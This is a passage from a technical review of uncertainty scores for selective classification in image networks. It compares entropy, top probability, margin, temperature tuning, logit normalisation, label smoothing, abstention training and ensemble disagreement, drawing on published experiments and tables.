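In the first pair, entropy ranks the images differently from top probability and margin. The network gives two classes equal probability on the first image and would be right about half the time, while it would be right 70% of the time on the second. Ranking by entropy still accepts the first image before the second, because only two classes share the probability. Suppose an operator has 100 images of each kind and enough staff to review 100. If the system ranks by entropy, it answers the images of the first kind and makes about 50 errors, compared with about 30 if it ranks by top probability.

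In the second pair, only the margin gives the wrong order. It ranks the image with the 0.55 top probability higher because that image's second-highest probability is much lower, but a low second probability doesn't make the answer more likely to be right. The chance of error depends on the total probability of all the other classes, which is 0.45 for this image and 0.40 for the other.

Splitting entropy into two parts shows why it can stray so far from the chance of error:

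H(p) = h(m) + (1 − m) × H(rest)

Here h(m) is the entropy of a two-class prediction with top probability m, and H(rest) is the entropy of the other classes after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. The first term depends only on the top probability. The second also depends on how the network spreads the remaining probability, and with K classes it can be as large as (1 − m) log(K − 1). The table shows the possible range when the top probability is 0.9.

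| Classes | Entropy if one other class has the remaining 0.1 | Entropy if all other classes share it equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.325 | 0.435 |
| 10 | 0.325 | 0.545 |
| 100 | 0.325 | 0.785 |
| 1,000 | 0.325 | 1.016 |

The chance of error is 10% in every row. With a thousand classes, entropy can reach about 1.02, well above the 0.693 of a 50/50 split between two classes. Even an image with a top probability of 0.93 has higher entropy than the 50/50 split if the network spreads the remaining 0.07 evenly over the other classes. An entropy threshold on a problem like ImageNet therefore depends partly on how the network distributes tiny probabilities over hundreds of classes.

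The Gini index is much less sensitive to this. It always lies between the chance of error and twice that chance, whatever the number of classes. For the thousand-class prediction it is 0.19, far below the coin flip's 0.5. It can still misorder images whose chances of error are closer together. A prediction with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has a Gini index of 0.60, so the coin flip again ranks as more certain, even though its chance of error is 0.5 rather than 0.4.

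### When entropy's order is more useful

Some users need the full probability vector, not just the predicted class. An ecologist, for example, might feed these vectors into a model that estimates how common each species is. A vector that spreads probability over many species then adds uncertainty to many of the estimates. Log loss is a reasonable way to measure this effect, and entropy is the score that matches log loss.

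Entropy can also be the better score when the system offers a shortlist. Suppose it gives a technician its two most probable classes and counts as wrong only when neither is the true class. The prediction (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) now has no chance of error, while (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a 20% chance, so entropy correctly ranks the first as more certain. The exact score for this task is the sum of the two highest probabilities.

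The last reason is that the probabilities may be wrong. Hofman and colleagues stress that their result assumes the scores accurately reflect the expected loss on each image. A network can be far too confident in its top class while the other probabilities still contain useful evidence of a possible error. A blurred photograph, for instance, may leave small amounts of probability on dozens of unrelated classes. Entropy takes this spread into account, unlike top probability. Whether that helps depends on the network and has to be tested on labelled images.

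### Tests on trained classifiers

Hofman and colleagues tested whether matching the score to the loss improves results, using a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) that predicted forest cover type from map data. They ranked cases by each of the three expected losses, rejected the most uncertain, and measured the loss on the rest. The matching score gave the best results for each loss. Its advantage was clearest when they counted errors, where top probability beat entropy, as expected from the theory.

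The gap can be smaller on images. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, notes that the scores differ little when only a few classes are plausible for each image, as on CIFAR-10. If a network splits nearly all its probability between cat and dog, for example, the problem effectively has two classes.

Kuboyama used AUGRC to compare top probability, negative entropy and margin on trained CIFAR classifiers. Each comparison kept the network and its predictions fixed, so any difference in AUGRC came from how the scores ordered the images. The first four comparisons covered two networks on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and each score had the best AUGRC at least once. Top probability's theoretical advantage therefore did not make it reliably the best score on real networks.

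The experiment also measured how many labels it takes to find the winner. Kuboyama hid the labels of 10,000 test images and revealed them one at a time, starting with the images that the scores ranked most differently. He stopped when no combination of the labels still hidden could change the winner. Across ten comparisons with five types of network, this took between 68% and 91% of the labels. Revealing labels in a random order took more, 98% on average in the first four comparisons.

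Much of this labeling is unavoidable. Even someone who knew all the labels in advance and picked the most decisive ones would need 34% to 67% of the full set to prove the result. For one CIFAR-100 network, about 3,900 labels were enough to prove that the best score beat one of the other two, and about 3,100 were enough to prove that it beat the other, but proving both at once took about 6,700.

When Kuboyama accepted any score whose AUGRC was within 0.0005 of the best, the share of labels needed fell to between 50% and 67%. With 10,000 images, that tolerance corresponds to fifty errors each ranked a thousand places too high. These figures are for a guarantee that holds whatever the hidden labels are. An operator who accepts some chance of choosing the wrong score could estimate the difference between scores from a smaller random sample. The guarantee also applies only to those 10,000 test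 images, which the developers of the first four networks had already used during development.

An operator could instead train a separate model to predict the expected loss, though this doesn't guarantee a better score. Franc and colleagues give two algorithms for it. Kuboyama tried a simple version on two-class problems with tabular data, where entropy, top probability and margin all rank examples in the same order. Of 54 comparisons, the classifier's own confidence did better in 35, the predicted loss in 17, and they tied in two.

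When performance is measured by the number of errors across many classes, top probability is still the natural starting point, because it needs no tuning and is optimal if the probabilities are correct. An operator with labelled images can test whether entropy or margin does better at the required coverage. Cattelan and Silva's comparison of scores on 84 ImageNet classifiers, covered in the next section, shows that adjusting the logits first can matter more than which of these scores is used.

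### Ordered grades and a score matched to kappa

Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a five-step scale from 0 (none) to 4 (proliferative). Mistaking grade 0 for grade 4 is much worse than mistaking it for grade 1. Entropy can't reflect this because it depends only on the probabilities, not on which grades they belong to. Probability split evenly between grades 0 and 1 gives the same entropy as an even split between grades 0 and 4, and the same top probability, margin and Gini index.

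Researchers usually evaluate such systems with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each error by the square of its distance:

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Cᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Cᵢⱼ is the number of images with predicted grade i and true grade j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if predictions and true grades were unrelated but each grade came up as often as it does now. The values below are on a scale with a maximum of 100.

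Jaskari and colleagues applied the expected-loss idea to this measure. Kappa for a single image is always zero, so they needed a set of other images to add it to. Their score works as follows:

1. Count the predicted and true grades on a set of validation images and put them in a table.
2. For a new image, add one case to the table with predicted grade j and true grade i, and recompute kappa. Repeat this for every pair of grades.
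3. Average the resulting kappas, weighting each pair by pᵢ × pⱼ.
4. Use the negative of this average as the uncertainty.

They tested the score in 2022 with networks trained either on images from a Finnish hospital district or on EyePACS, a large American collection. The test sets also included Messidor-2 from France and APTOS from India. The table gives kappa for their deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks.

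| Trained on | Tested on | No referral | 50% referred by entropy | 50% referred by matched score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish hospital | Finnish hospital | 81.1 | 78.4 | 89.5 |
| Finnish hospital | EyePACS | 64.5 | 66.4 | 80.5 |
| Finnish hospital | Messidor-2 | 63.7 | 83.2 | 65.0 |
| Finnish hospital | APTOS | 71.0 | 79.9 | 33.7 |
| EyePACS | EyePACS | 81.3 | 86.4 | 92.2 |
| EyePACS | Finnish hospital | 69.6 | 62.3 | 81.6 |
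| EyePACS | Messidor-2 | 81.4 | 93.8 | 92.0 |
| EyePACS | APTOS | 85.4 | 94.8 | 62.3 |

Referring half of the Finnish images by entropy lowered the Finnish-trained ensemble's kappa, while referring half by the matched score raised it by more than eight points. Of the ten methods that Jaskari and colleagues trained on the Finnish data, nine got worse when they referred 30% of images by entropy, and all ten improved with the matched score. Entropy did better on APTOS, where all ten EyePACS-trained methods reached a kappa above 92 with half the images referred by entropy, and none exceeded 67 with the matched score.

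Jaskari and colleagues conclude that the matched score works well on data like the training data and less well on other data. They suggest that differences in grading may be partly responsible, since there is no agreed grade for eyes already treated, and graders may guess when a photograph is poor. But unfamiliar data alone can't explain the pattern, because the matched score also did better when the ensemble moved from Finnish to American images and from American to Finnish ones.

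The mix of grades is another possible explanation. The share of images showing any retinopathy is 26% in the EyePACS test set, 32% in the Finnish one, 42% in Messidor-2 and 51% in APTOS. The matched score won on the two sets with the lowest shares and lost on the two with the highest.

This could happen, for example, with 100 validation images in three grades. The classifier correctly labels 80 images of grade 0, six of grade 1 and four of grade 2. It confuses grades 0 and 1 three times in each direction, and grades 1 and 2 twice in each direction. The matched score for a new image depends on the following averages.

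| New image | Average kappa after adding it |
|---|---|
| None added | 0.8317 |
| Certainly grade 0 | 0.8320 |
| Equally likely to be grade 1 or 2 | 0.8335 |
| Certainly grade 2 | 0.8476 |

The matched score ranks an eye with equal predicted probabilities for grades 1 and 2 above, for keeping, a healthy eye classified with certainty. Keeping the rarer grades widens the spread of grades, which increases the disagreement expected by chance and so raises kappa. A system using this score may therefore refer healthy eyes classified with confidence and keep diseased eyes with uncertain grades, which is a poor use of a doctor's time even if kappa rises.

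The same effect could explain the collapse on APTOS. Half of those images show retinopathy, so after 50% referral the retained half could contain hardly any healthy eyes. The remaining grades would be closer together, which reduces chance disagreement and makes each error lower kappa more. On the Finnish images, entropy may instead retain mostly healthy eyes, since only 201 of the 11,285 test images have grade 3 or 4. If the network is most certain about healthy eyes, kappa can fall even when the error rate among the retained images also falls, as in the earlier two-class example. The drop from 81.1 to 78.4 therefore doesn't prove that ranking by entropy retained the wrong images.

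A loss defined for each image separately avoids this dependence on the other images. With squared grade distance as the loss, an even split between grades 0 and 1 gives an expected loss of 0.5 if the system answers 0. An even split between grades 0 and 4 gives an expected loss of 4 even with the best answer, grade 2. This loss assumes that all steps on the scale are equally large, which is debatable for a disease.

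In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, Haas and Hüllermeier (2025) instead split the grading task into two-class questions that respect the order of the grades, and combine the uncertainty of each. On 23 tabular datasets, their scores detected errors significantly better than ordinary entropy, judged by both the error rate and the average distance between predicted and true grades. They haven't shown the same for images.

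They also advise against building the order of the grades into the training loss. If an image is equally likely to have any of three neighbouring grades, a loss based on absolute distance is lowest when the network puts all its probability on the middle one. That grade is a sensible prediction, but the entropy is then zero and the network appears certain. Training with log loss preserves the uncertainty, and the score can account for the order afterwards.

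## Adjusting the probabilities and the training

The scores compared so far use the network's probabilities unchanged. An operator can also adjust the logits before computing a score, or train the network differently.

### How temperature reorders images

Dividing all logits by a temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2, so the prediction (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) becomes (0.49, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) before rescaling and (0.942, 0.019, 0.019, 0.019) after. The prediction (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) doesn't change, because two equal probabilities stay equal at any temperature.

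| Temperature | Entropy of (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | Entropy of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

Entropy ranks the even split as more certain at a temperature of 1 and less certain at 0.5, with the order reversing at about 0.76. The network's output for each image is unchanged, but a lower temperature gives less weight to small probabilities, which often contribute most of the entropy when there are many classes. For example, with a thousand classes and a top probability of 0.9, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces entropy from 1.02 to 0.0002 if the remaining 0.1 is spread evenly, but only from 0.33 to 0.07 if one other class has all of it. The order of these two images therefore also reverses.

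Temperature can also change the ranking of predictions by top probability. A prediction of (0.48, 0.48, 0.04) initially ranks above one with 0.40 on the top class and 0.10 on each of six others. At a temperature of 0.5, their top probabilities become 0.50 and 0.73, so the order reverses. With only two classes, temperature can't change the ranking under either score, because both scores depend only on the distance between the two logits, and dividing by T scales every such distance by the same factor.

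As the temperature approaches zero, all classes except the top two lose their influence. Cattelan and Silva use this to show that the top probability at a low temperature ranks images almost exactly as the logit margin does. The same holds for entropy, because at a low temperature it behaves like the entropy of a two-class prediction.

### Tuning for calibration or for ranking

The usual way to choose a temperature is to minimise the average log loss on labelled images that the network didn't train on. This improves calibration, but it also limits how far the temperature can fall, because log loss penalises a wrong answer more heavily the more confident it is. AURC sets no such limit, because it depends only on the order of the images.

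Cattelan and Silva therefore chose the temperature with the lowest AURC. AURC changes in jumps as images swap places in the ranking, so they couldn't use gradient-based optimisation and tried every temperature from 0.01 to 3 in steps of 0.01. The best values were generally below 1. On ImageNet, tuning for calibration cut the expected calibration error of top probability from 0.131 to 0.030, while tuning for AURC left it at 0.104. An operator who needs both a good ranking and calibrated probabilities may need a separate temperature for each.

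They also proposed logit p-normalisation, which in effect gives each image its own temperature:

z′ₖ = (zₖ − μ) / (τ ‖z − μ‖ₚ), where ‖z − μ‖ₚ = (Σⱼ |zⱼ − μ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here μ is the mean of the image's logits and τ is a temperature shared by all images. The operator can apply softmax to the new logits and compute entropy as before, or use the largest new logit as the confidence score. If the operator uses the largest logit, τ does not affect the ranking, so p is the only number to tune.

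For the logits 5, 2, 1 and 0, the mean is 2 and the centred values are 3, 0, −1 and −2. With p = 4, the norm is (81 + 0 + 1 + 16)^(1/4) = 3.15, and the confidence score is 3/3.15 = 0.95. If the first logit were 3 instead of 5, the score would be 0.84. Doubling all the logits would leave both scores unchanged, although it would raise both top probabilities. The method also works when only the probabilities are available, because their logarithms differ from the logits by a constant that centring removes.

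### Results on 84 ImageNet classifiers

Cattelan and Silva tested these adjustments on 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. They tuned on 5,000 images, measured the results on another 45,000, and repeated this for ten random splits. The table shows two of the networks' NAURC, which is 0 for a perfect order and 1 for a random one. EfficientNet-V2-XL had the worst AUROC of the 523 ImageNet classifiers that Galil and colleagues compared, while VGG16 is an older and less accurate network.

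| Network | Score | Unadjusted | Temperature tuned for calibration | Temperature tuned for AURC | p-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | Entropy | 0.597 | 0.430 | 0.194 | 0.172 |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | Top probability | 0.440 | 0.351 | 0.196 | 0.173 |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | Logit margin | 0.194 | – | – | 0.173 |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | Largest logit | 0.768 | – | – | 0.169 |
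| VGG16 | Entropy | 0.197 | 0.206 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| VGG16 | Top probability | 0.184 | 0.185 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| VGG16 | Logit margin | 0.205 | – | – | 0.205 |
| VGG16 | Largest logit | 0.338 | – | – | 0.202 |

On EfficientNet-V2-XL, entropy performed much worse than top probability at first, but equally well once both had a temperature tuned for AURC. With the p-normalised largest logit, the network reached a 2% error rate at 55.3% coverage; before, it couldn't reach that error rate at any coverage. On VGG16, tuning made little difference, and calibration made the entropy ranking slightly worse. Galil and colleagues had already found that calibrating the temperature improved the ranking for some classifiers and worsened it for others.

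On EfficientNet-V2-XL, the NAURC of tuned entropy matches that of the unadjusted logit margin to four decimals, which suggests a very low temperature. But its AUROC is oddly low, at 0.683 compared with 0.861 for tuned top probability. Rounding may be responsible, since at very low temperatures many entropies become too small for a computer to distinguish from zero. Anyone tuning entropy this way should check for large groups of tied scores.

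Across all 84 networks, unadjusted entropy never beat unadjusted top probability by more than 0.01 NAURC. The average gains over unadjusted top probability were:

| Score | Average gain in NAURC |
|---|---|
| Entropy, temperature tuned for calibration | 0.016 |
| Logit margin, no tuning | 0.055 |
| Top probability, temperature tuned for AURC | 0.058 |
| Entropy, temperature tuned for AURC | 0.059 |
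| Largest logit, p-normalised | 0.069 |

These averages count losses and gains below 0.01 as zero, assuming that an operator would notice when an adjustment doesn't help and keep using top probability. That check is less reliable with few labels. The logit margin gives most of the benefit without tuning, but it made VGG16 worse, so it needs the same check.

Tuning needs few labels. With 500 images, or one for every two classes, the average gain was still 0.067 for the p-normalised largest logit and 0.058 for tuned entropy. The gain for tuned top probability fell to 0.052 and varied more between splits. Cattelan and Silva recommend the normalised logit partly because it has only one setting, for which they tried just the whole numbers from 0 to 10.

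After normalisation, a network's accuracy almost completely determined its AURC. Some accurate networks had ranked their predictions poorly, so there had seemed to be a trade-off between accuracy and ranking quality, but normalisation largely removed it. Normalisation also improved results on corrupted images that were not used for tuning. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.8% on clean images to 58.9% at the second of five corruption levels. To get back to 80.8%, the system could answer 52.3% of the corrupted images when ranking by top probability and 58.6% when ranking by the normalised logit.

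### Too little confidence

Cattelan and Silva found that networks that gave many images a top probability above 0.999 usually ranked their errors well, while less confident networks gained most from tuning. They had expected overconfidence to cause bad rankings, but they describe the problem as underconfidence, in particular too much probability on the least likely classes.

They illustrate this with EfficientNet-B3. Before adjustment, the classes ranked 100th and below together had about twice the weight of the second-ranked class in the formula for top probability. Their combined weight fell to 0.005 times that of the second class after temperature tuning, and to 0.024 times after p-normalisation. Hundreds of very unlikely classes had therefore been affecting which images received high confidence. Entropy is even more sensitive to these low-ranked classes than top probability is, which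 is consistent with its worse performance before adjustment on EfficientNet-V2-XL.

An adjustment noticeably helped 58 of the 84 networks. The study first appeared in 2023 and used public networks of that time, so this proportion is not a reliable estimate for newer ones. It also compared already trained networks that differed in many ways, which made it hard to find the cause of the underconfidence. Cattelan and Silva suspected training methods that replace definite labels with softer ones.

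### Label smoothing and mixup

Label smoothing is the most common of these methods. Ordinary training gives the labelled class a target of 1 and every other class a target of 0. Label smoothing takes a share α of the target and spreads it evenly over all K classes, so with α = 0.1 and a thousand classes, the labelled class gets 0.9001 and every other class gets 0.0001. This discourages the network from fitting its training images too closely and often improves accuracy. But a network that reproduces these targets exactly has an entropy of about 1.0 even on a clear photograph.

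A uniform loss of confidence wouldn't change the order of the top probabilities. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, explain the damage by how label smoothing acts on individual logits during training. Compared with ordinary log loss, it adds a downward push on the logit of class k equal to

α(qₖ − 1/K)

where qₖ is the true probability of that class. The 1/K part is the same for every logit, so it doesn't affect the softmax probabilities. The rest pushes the predicted class down more when the prediction is more likely to be right. Take two images to which the network gives the same top probability, although one prediction has a 95% chance of being right and the other only 40%. With α = 0.1 and a thousand classes, the push is about 0.095 for the reliable prediction and 0.040 for the unreliable one. On an image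 that the network gets wrong, most of the push falls on the true class instead, which makes the wrong answer look better by comparison.

This argument concerns individual training steps, so it isn't enough to predict how a finished network will rank new images. Xia and colleagues therefore trained networks from scratch and varied only α. They used a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network that classifies each pixel of street scenes. Label smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the networks answered nearly everything, but raised it at lower coverage, and a larger α raised it more. On ImageNet, no smoothed network could meet a 1% error limit unless it rejected almost every image. Xia and colleagues ranked images by top probability and report that other scores computed from the softmax probabilities behaved similarly.

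One experiment mixed the ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes to test the networks on images they had learned less well. The table shows each network's errors when it answered only the 10% of the mixture (9,088 images) on which it was most confident.

| Smoothing α | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches | Error rate among answered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
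| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

Most of the additional errors came from sketches, as the explanation predicts, because the network is more often confidently wrong about them.

These later experiments also tested logit normalisation, which greatly improved the rankings of the smoothed networks but did little for those trained with ordinary log loss. Among images with the same top probability, the smoothed ResNet-50 tended to have a larger top logit when it was wrong, while the ordinary one showed no clear difference. Normalisation can use this pattern because it depends on the ratios between logits, whereas softmax depends on their differences. Considering only the two largest logits, 4 and 2 give the same softmax probability as 10 and 8, but the second logit is 50% of the first in one pair and 80% in the other, so the normalised score is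 lower for 10 and 8.

Xia and colleagues found that many of the public classifiers with poor rankings had been trained with label smoothing, often by default and without mention in the accompanying paper. Their controlled experiments show that label smoothing is enough to damage a ranking, but not that it caused every poor ranking among the public classifiers.

There is less evidence on mixup, which blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog, for example, has targets of 0.7 and 0.3. Both papers cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which mixup worsened error detection. Its soft targets may also reduce confidence, but mixup divides the target between two classes, while label smoothing spreads it over all of them, so the explanation for label smoothing doesn't directly apply. Xia and colleagues left mixup out of their training to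 avoid confusing its effect with that of label smoothing, and recommend studying it separately.

### Training a network to abstain

Developers can train a network to abstain on some inputs instead of adjusting its scores after training. Three such methods have been the main baselines.

SelectiveNet adds a selection output g between 0 and 1 to the network. For a target coverage c, its main loss is

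Σᵢ gᵢℓᵢ / Σᵢ gᵢ + λ max(0, c − ḡ)²

where ℓᵢ is the log loss on image i, ḡ is the average of g and λ sets the penalty for selecting too few images. The network can lower this loss by giving difficult images a small g. An auxiliary output learns to classify all the images equally, so that the shared part of the network doesn't ignore the difficult ones. Developers usually train a separate network for each target coverage.

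Deep Gamblers adds an abstention class to the K ordinary classes and uses the loss −log(p_y + p_abstain/o), with o between 1 and K. Probability placed on abstention therefore counts whichever class is correct, but only at 1/o of its value. If no class has a true probability above 1/o, putting all the probability on abstention minimizes the expected loss. With o = 2, for example, the network should put probability on the ordinary classes only if one of them is more likely than not.

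Self-adaptive training also adds an abstention class, with the loss −t log p_y − (1 − t) log p_abstain. The target t starts at 1 and gradually moves towards p_y, the probability the network gives to the labelled class. If this probability stays low, t falls and the loss puts more weight on abstention.

In *Towards Better Selective Classification*, Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) tested whether these selection mechanisms are worth using after training. They trained networks with each method, discarded the selection output or abstention class, and ranked images by the highest probability among the ordinary classes. The table shows error rates on ImageNet100, a 100-class version of ImageNet.

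| Training | All images answered | 80% answered, own selection mechanism | 80% answered, top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 14.3% | – | 5.0% |
| SelectiveNet | 13.8% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Deep Gamblers | 13.5% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Self-adaptive training | 13.6% | 5.2% | 4.5% |

Selecting images by top probability worked better than using the trained mechanism in every case. At this coverage, even the ordinary network beat all three methods when they used their own mechanisms. Feng and colleagues conclude that the specialised training helps mainly by producing a better classifier, which fits the lower error rates at full coverage. A separate selection output can also fail on new images, by accepting ones the classifier predicts with low confidence or rejecting ones it predicts with high confidence. At a target coverage of 10%, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 99%, the same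 as guessing among a hundred classes. Feng and colleagues suspect this happened because training barely penalised it for ignoring most of the images.

CIFAR-10 was an exception. At 70% coverage, selecting by Deep Gamblers' abstention class gave an error rate of 0.30%, compared with 0.43% for top probability. The difference is about nine errors in 7,000 answers, which is too small to be strong evidence that the abstention class is better.

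Entropy also beat the trained mechanisms in most comparisons, but it usually did slightly worse than top probability. On the ordinary ImageNet100 network, its error rate at 80% coverage was 5.3%, compared with 5.0% for top probability. For Deep Gamblers, the rates were 4.8% and 4.5%. On CIFAR-10, the two scores performed practically equally.

### Penalising entropy during training

Feng and colleagues also used entropy in training, by adding it to the loss:

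L_new = L + βH(p)

This penalty pushes the network toward confident predictions on all training images, which is roughly the opposite of label smoothing. β was 0.01 or 0.001, so fitting the labels still mattered more than being confident. The idea comes from semi-supervised learning, where the same penalty lets a network learn from unlabeled images. Methods such as SelectiveNet give difficult images little weight, and the penalty lets the network make use of them again.

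| Dataset and coverage | Self-adaptive training, own mechanism | Same network, top probability | With entropy penalty, top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100, 100% | 13.6% | 13.6% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet100, 50% | 1.18% | 0.88% | 0.62% |
| StanfordCars, 100% | 37.7% | 37.7% | 32.5% |
| StanfordCars, 70% | 21.3% | 20.7% | 15.8% |
| Food101, 100% | 16.4% | 16.4% | 16.3% |
| Food101, 70% | 4.89% | 3.52% | 3.52% |

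On StanfordCars, the penalty raised the classifier's accuracy by about five percentage points, so the lower error rate at 70% coverage isn't good evidence of a better ranking. The evidence from ImageNet100 is better, because the error rate at 50% coverage fell by almost a third while accuracy hardly changed. On Food101, a collection of food photographs, the penalty gave no gain at 70% coverage and small gains at lower coverage. The results suggest the penalty is worth trying when training a new network, but its benefit depends on the data.

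### Later comparisons

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) found less difference between the methods in a much broader comparison. It tested 18 methods, including the three above, versions that rank by top probability, versions with the entropy penalty, and ensembles, on 44 image and tabular datasets. Earlier comparisons had covered at most seven methods and ten datasets. The tests measured error rates, whether each method kept to its target coverage, which classes it rejected and how it behaved on unfamiliar data. No method was best overall, and most differences weren't statistically significant. These results make a universal ranking hard to defend, though the methods may still differ on a particular dataset.

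More recent work tries to repair the selection output instead of discarding it. SelectiveNet learns which images are difficult from its training loss, but a network can fit nearly all its training images, including ones it would get wrong if they were new. Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, add a term that pulls the selection output towards the network's own top probability m:

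μ(g − m^γ)²

Here μ sets the strength of the pull, and γ sets how steeply the target falls as the top probability declines. The table gives their error rates at 70% coverage.

| Dataset | SelectiveNet, own output | SelectiveNet, top probability | SYNC, own output | SYNC, top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 12.1% | 8.9% | 9.3% | 8.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | 8.3% | 8.5% | 7.3% | 9.0% |
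| StanfordCars | 23.7% | 23.1% | 22.7% | 23.1% |

SYNC clearly improved the selection output on CIFAR-100, but top probability was still better. On ImageNet-100, SYNC's selection output beat top probability, contrary to the pattern Feng and colleagues had found. That advantage disappeared at low coverage. When the systems classified only 10% of images, SelectiveNet ranked by top probability had an error rate of 0.2%, compared with 0.9% for SYNC's selection output. The differences on StanfordCars were about as large as the variation between runs.

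Mishra and colleagues also tried negative entropy as the training target on CIFAR-100. At 70% coverage, the selection output's error rate was 12.8%, compared with 10.0% when the target was top probability with γ = 1. Their main tables compare SYNC only with SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, and so don't show whether SYNC improves on self-adaptive training with an entropy penalty, or on an ordinary network with a tuned temperature.

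Ordinary softmax training has also done about as well as a more complex method outside image classification. In *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) found that its selective prediction on spoken commands was comparable to that of evidential training, in which a network predicts a distribution over possible class probabilities.

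## Entropy from several networks: total uncertainty and disagreement

The scores so far use one set of class probabilities per image. Retraining the network from a different random start would change these probabilities slightly for most images and greatly for a few. An operator who runs several networks can average their predictions and measure how much they disagree.

### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

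A deep ensemble consists of several copies of one network design that differ only in the randomness of their training. Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*, describe how it works. With M networks, the steps are:

1. Train each network on the whole training set, with its own random starting weights and its own random order of images.
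2. Run a new image through every network and keep the M probability vectors, p₁ to p_M.
3. Average them class by class to get p̄ = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ.
4. Predict the class with the highest average probability and compute the entropy of the average, H(p̄).

Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same image through the network several times, each time with different units switched off. The averaging and the entropy calculation are the same as for a deep ensemble.

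### Splitting the total

The entropy of the average is never lower than the average of the members' entropies. The difference is the mutual information, I:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

To see what I measures, write pₘₖ for the probability that member m gives class k. Since p̄ₖ is the average of the pₘₖ, the total entropy is −(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ log p̄ₖ. Subtracting the members' mean entropy, −(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ log pₘₖ, leaves

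I = (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ log(pₘₖ / p̄ₖ)

Disagreement is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each member's prediction and the ensemble's. It is zero when all members predict the same probabilities and grows as their predictions differ more.

The term "mutual information" comes from information theory. Suppose someone picks a member at random and then draws a class using that member's probabilities. The total entropy is the uncertainty about the class before learning which member was picked, and the mean entropy is the average uncertainty afterwards. Mutual information is the reduction, so with M members it can't exceed log M, which is 0.69 for two members and 1.61 for five.

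The table shows four images, each classified by two members. Each prediction gives the probability of the first of two classes.

| Members' predictions | Average | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

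The first two images have the same total for different reasons. When the members give 0.9 and 0.1, each has fairly high confidence, but the answer depends on random differences in training. This suggests that the image is unusual and that the training set doesn't determine its class, so more training images like it might help. When both members give 0.5, the image may be ambiguous, such as a blurred photograph that could show either class. A sharper photograph would then help more than further training.

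### Which quantity to rank by

In both of these cases the ensemble has an even chance of being wrong, if its average probabilities are right, so the decision whether to accept its answer should be the same. Total entropy and top average probability are the same for both images, but mutual information is not. Mutual information ranks the image with two predictions of 0.5 as equal to the one with two predictions of 0.99, and as more trustworthy than the one with an average of 0.85. A system that used this ranking could answer an image it had an even chance of getting wrong before one it would get right 85% of the time.

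This matters because many errors on ordinary test images come from ambiguity, and the members may all agree that an image is ambiguous. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on CIFAR-100 with a deep ensemble and with their own singular value ensemble, which needs fewer resources. Each had four members. A layer's weights can be split into a set of directions and a strength for each, known as a singular value. A singular value ensemble starts from one pretrained network, keeps the directions fixed and lets each member learn its own strengths. The table gives the accuracy among answered images.

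| Ensemble | Ranked by | 100% answered | 90% | 80% | 70% | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | Top probability | 85.1% | 90.3% | 94.2% | 97.1% | 0.028 |
| Deep | Mutual information | 85.1% | 89.0% | 92.4% | 95.4% | 0.034 |
| Singular value | Top probability | 85.8% | 90.6% | 94.4% | 96.9% | 0.028 |
| Singular value | Mutual information | 85.8% | 89.4% | 92.6% | 95.1% | 0.035 |

With either ensemble, ranking by mutual information left about 144 more errors among 8,000 answers at 80% coverage. This shows that disagreement alone is a poor choice, but the comparison didn't include total entropy, so we can't tell how well that would have done.

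Cattelan and Silva, in *On the performance of uncertainty estimation methods*, reached a similar conclusion on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They kept each ensemble's predictions fixed and changed only the score. The highest average class probability was the best score or close to the best over much of the risk-coverage curve. Mutual information and two measures of variance between members did about as well on CIFAR-10, where there were few errors, but worse on CIFAR-100.

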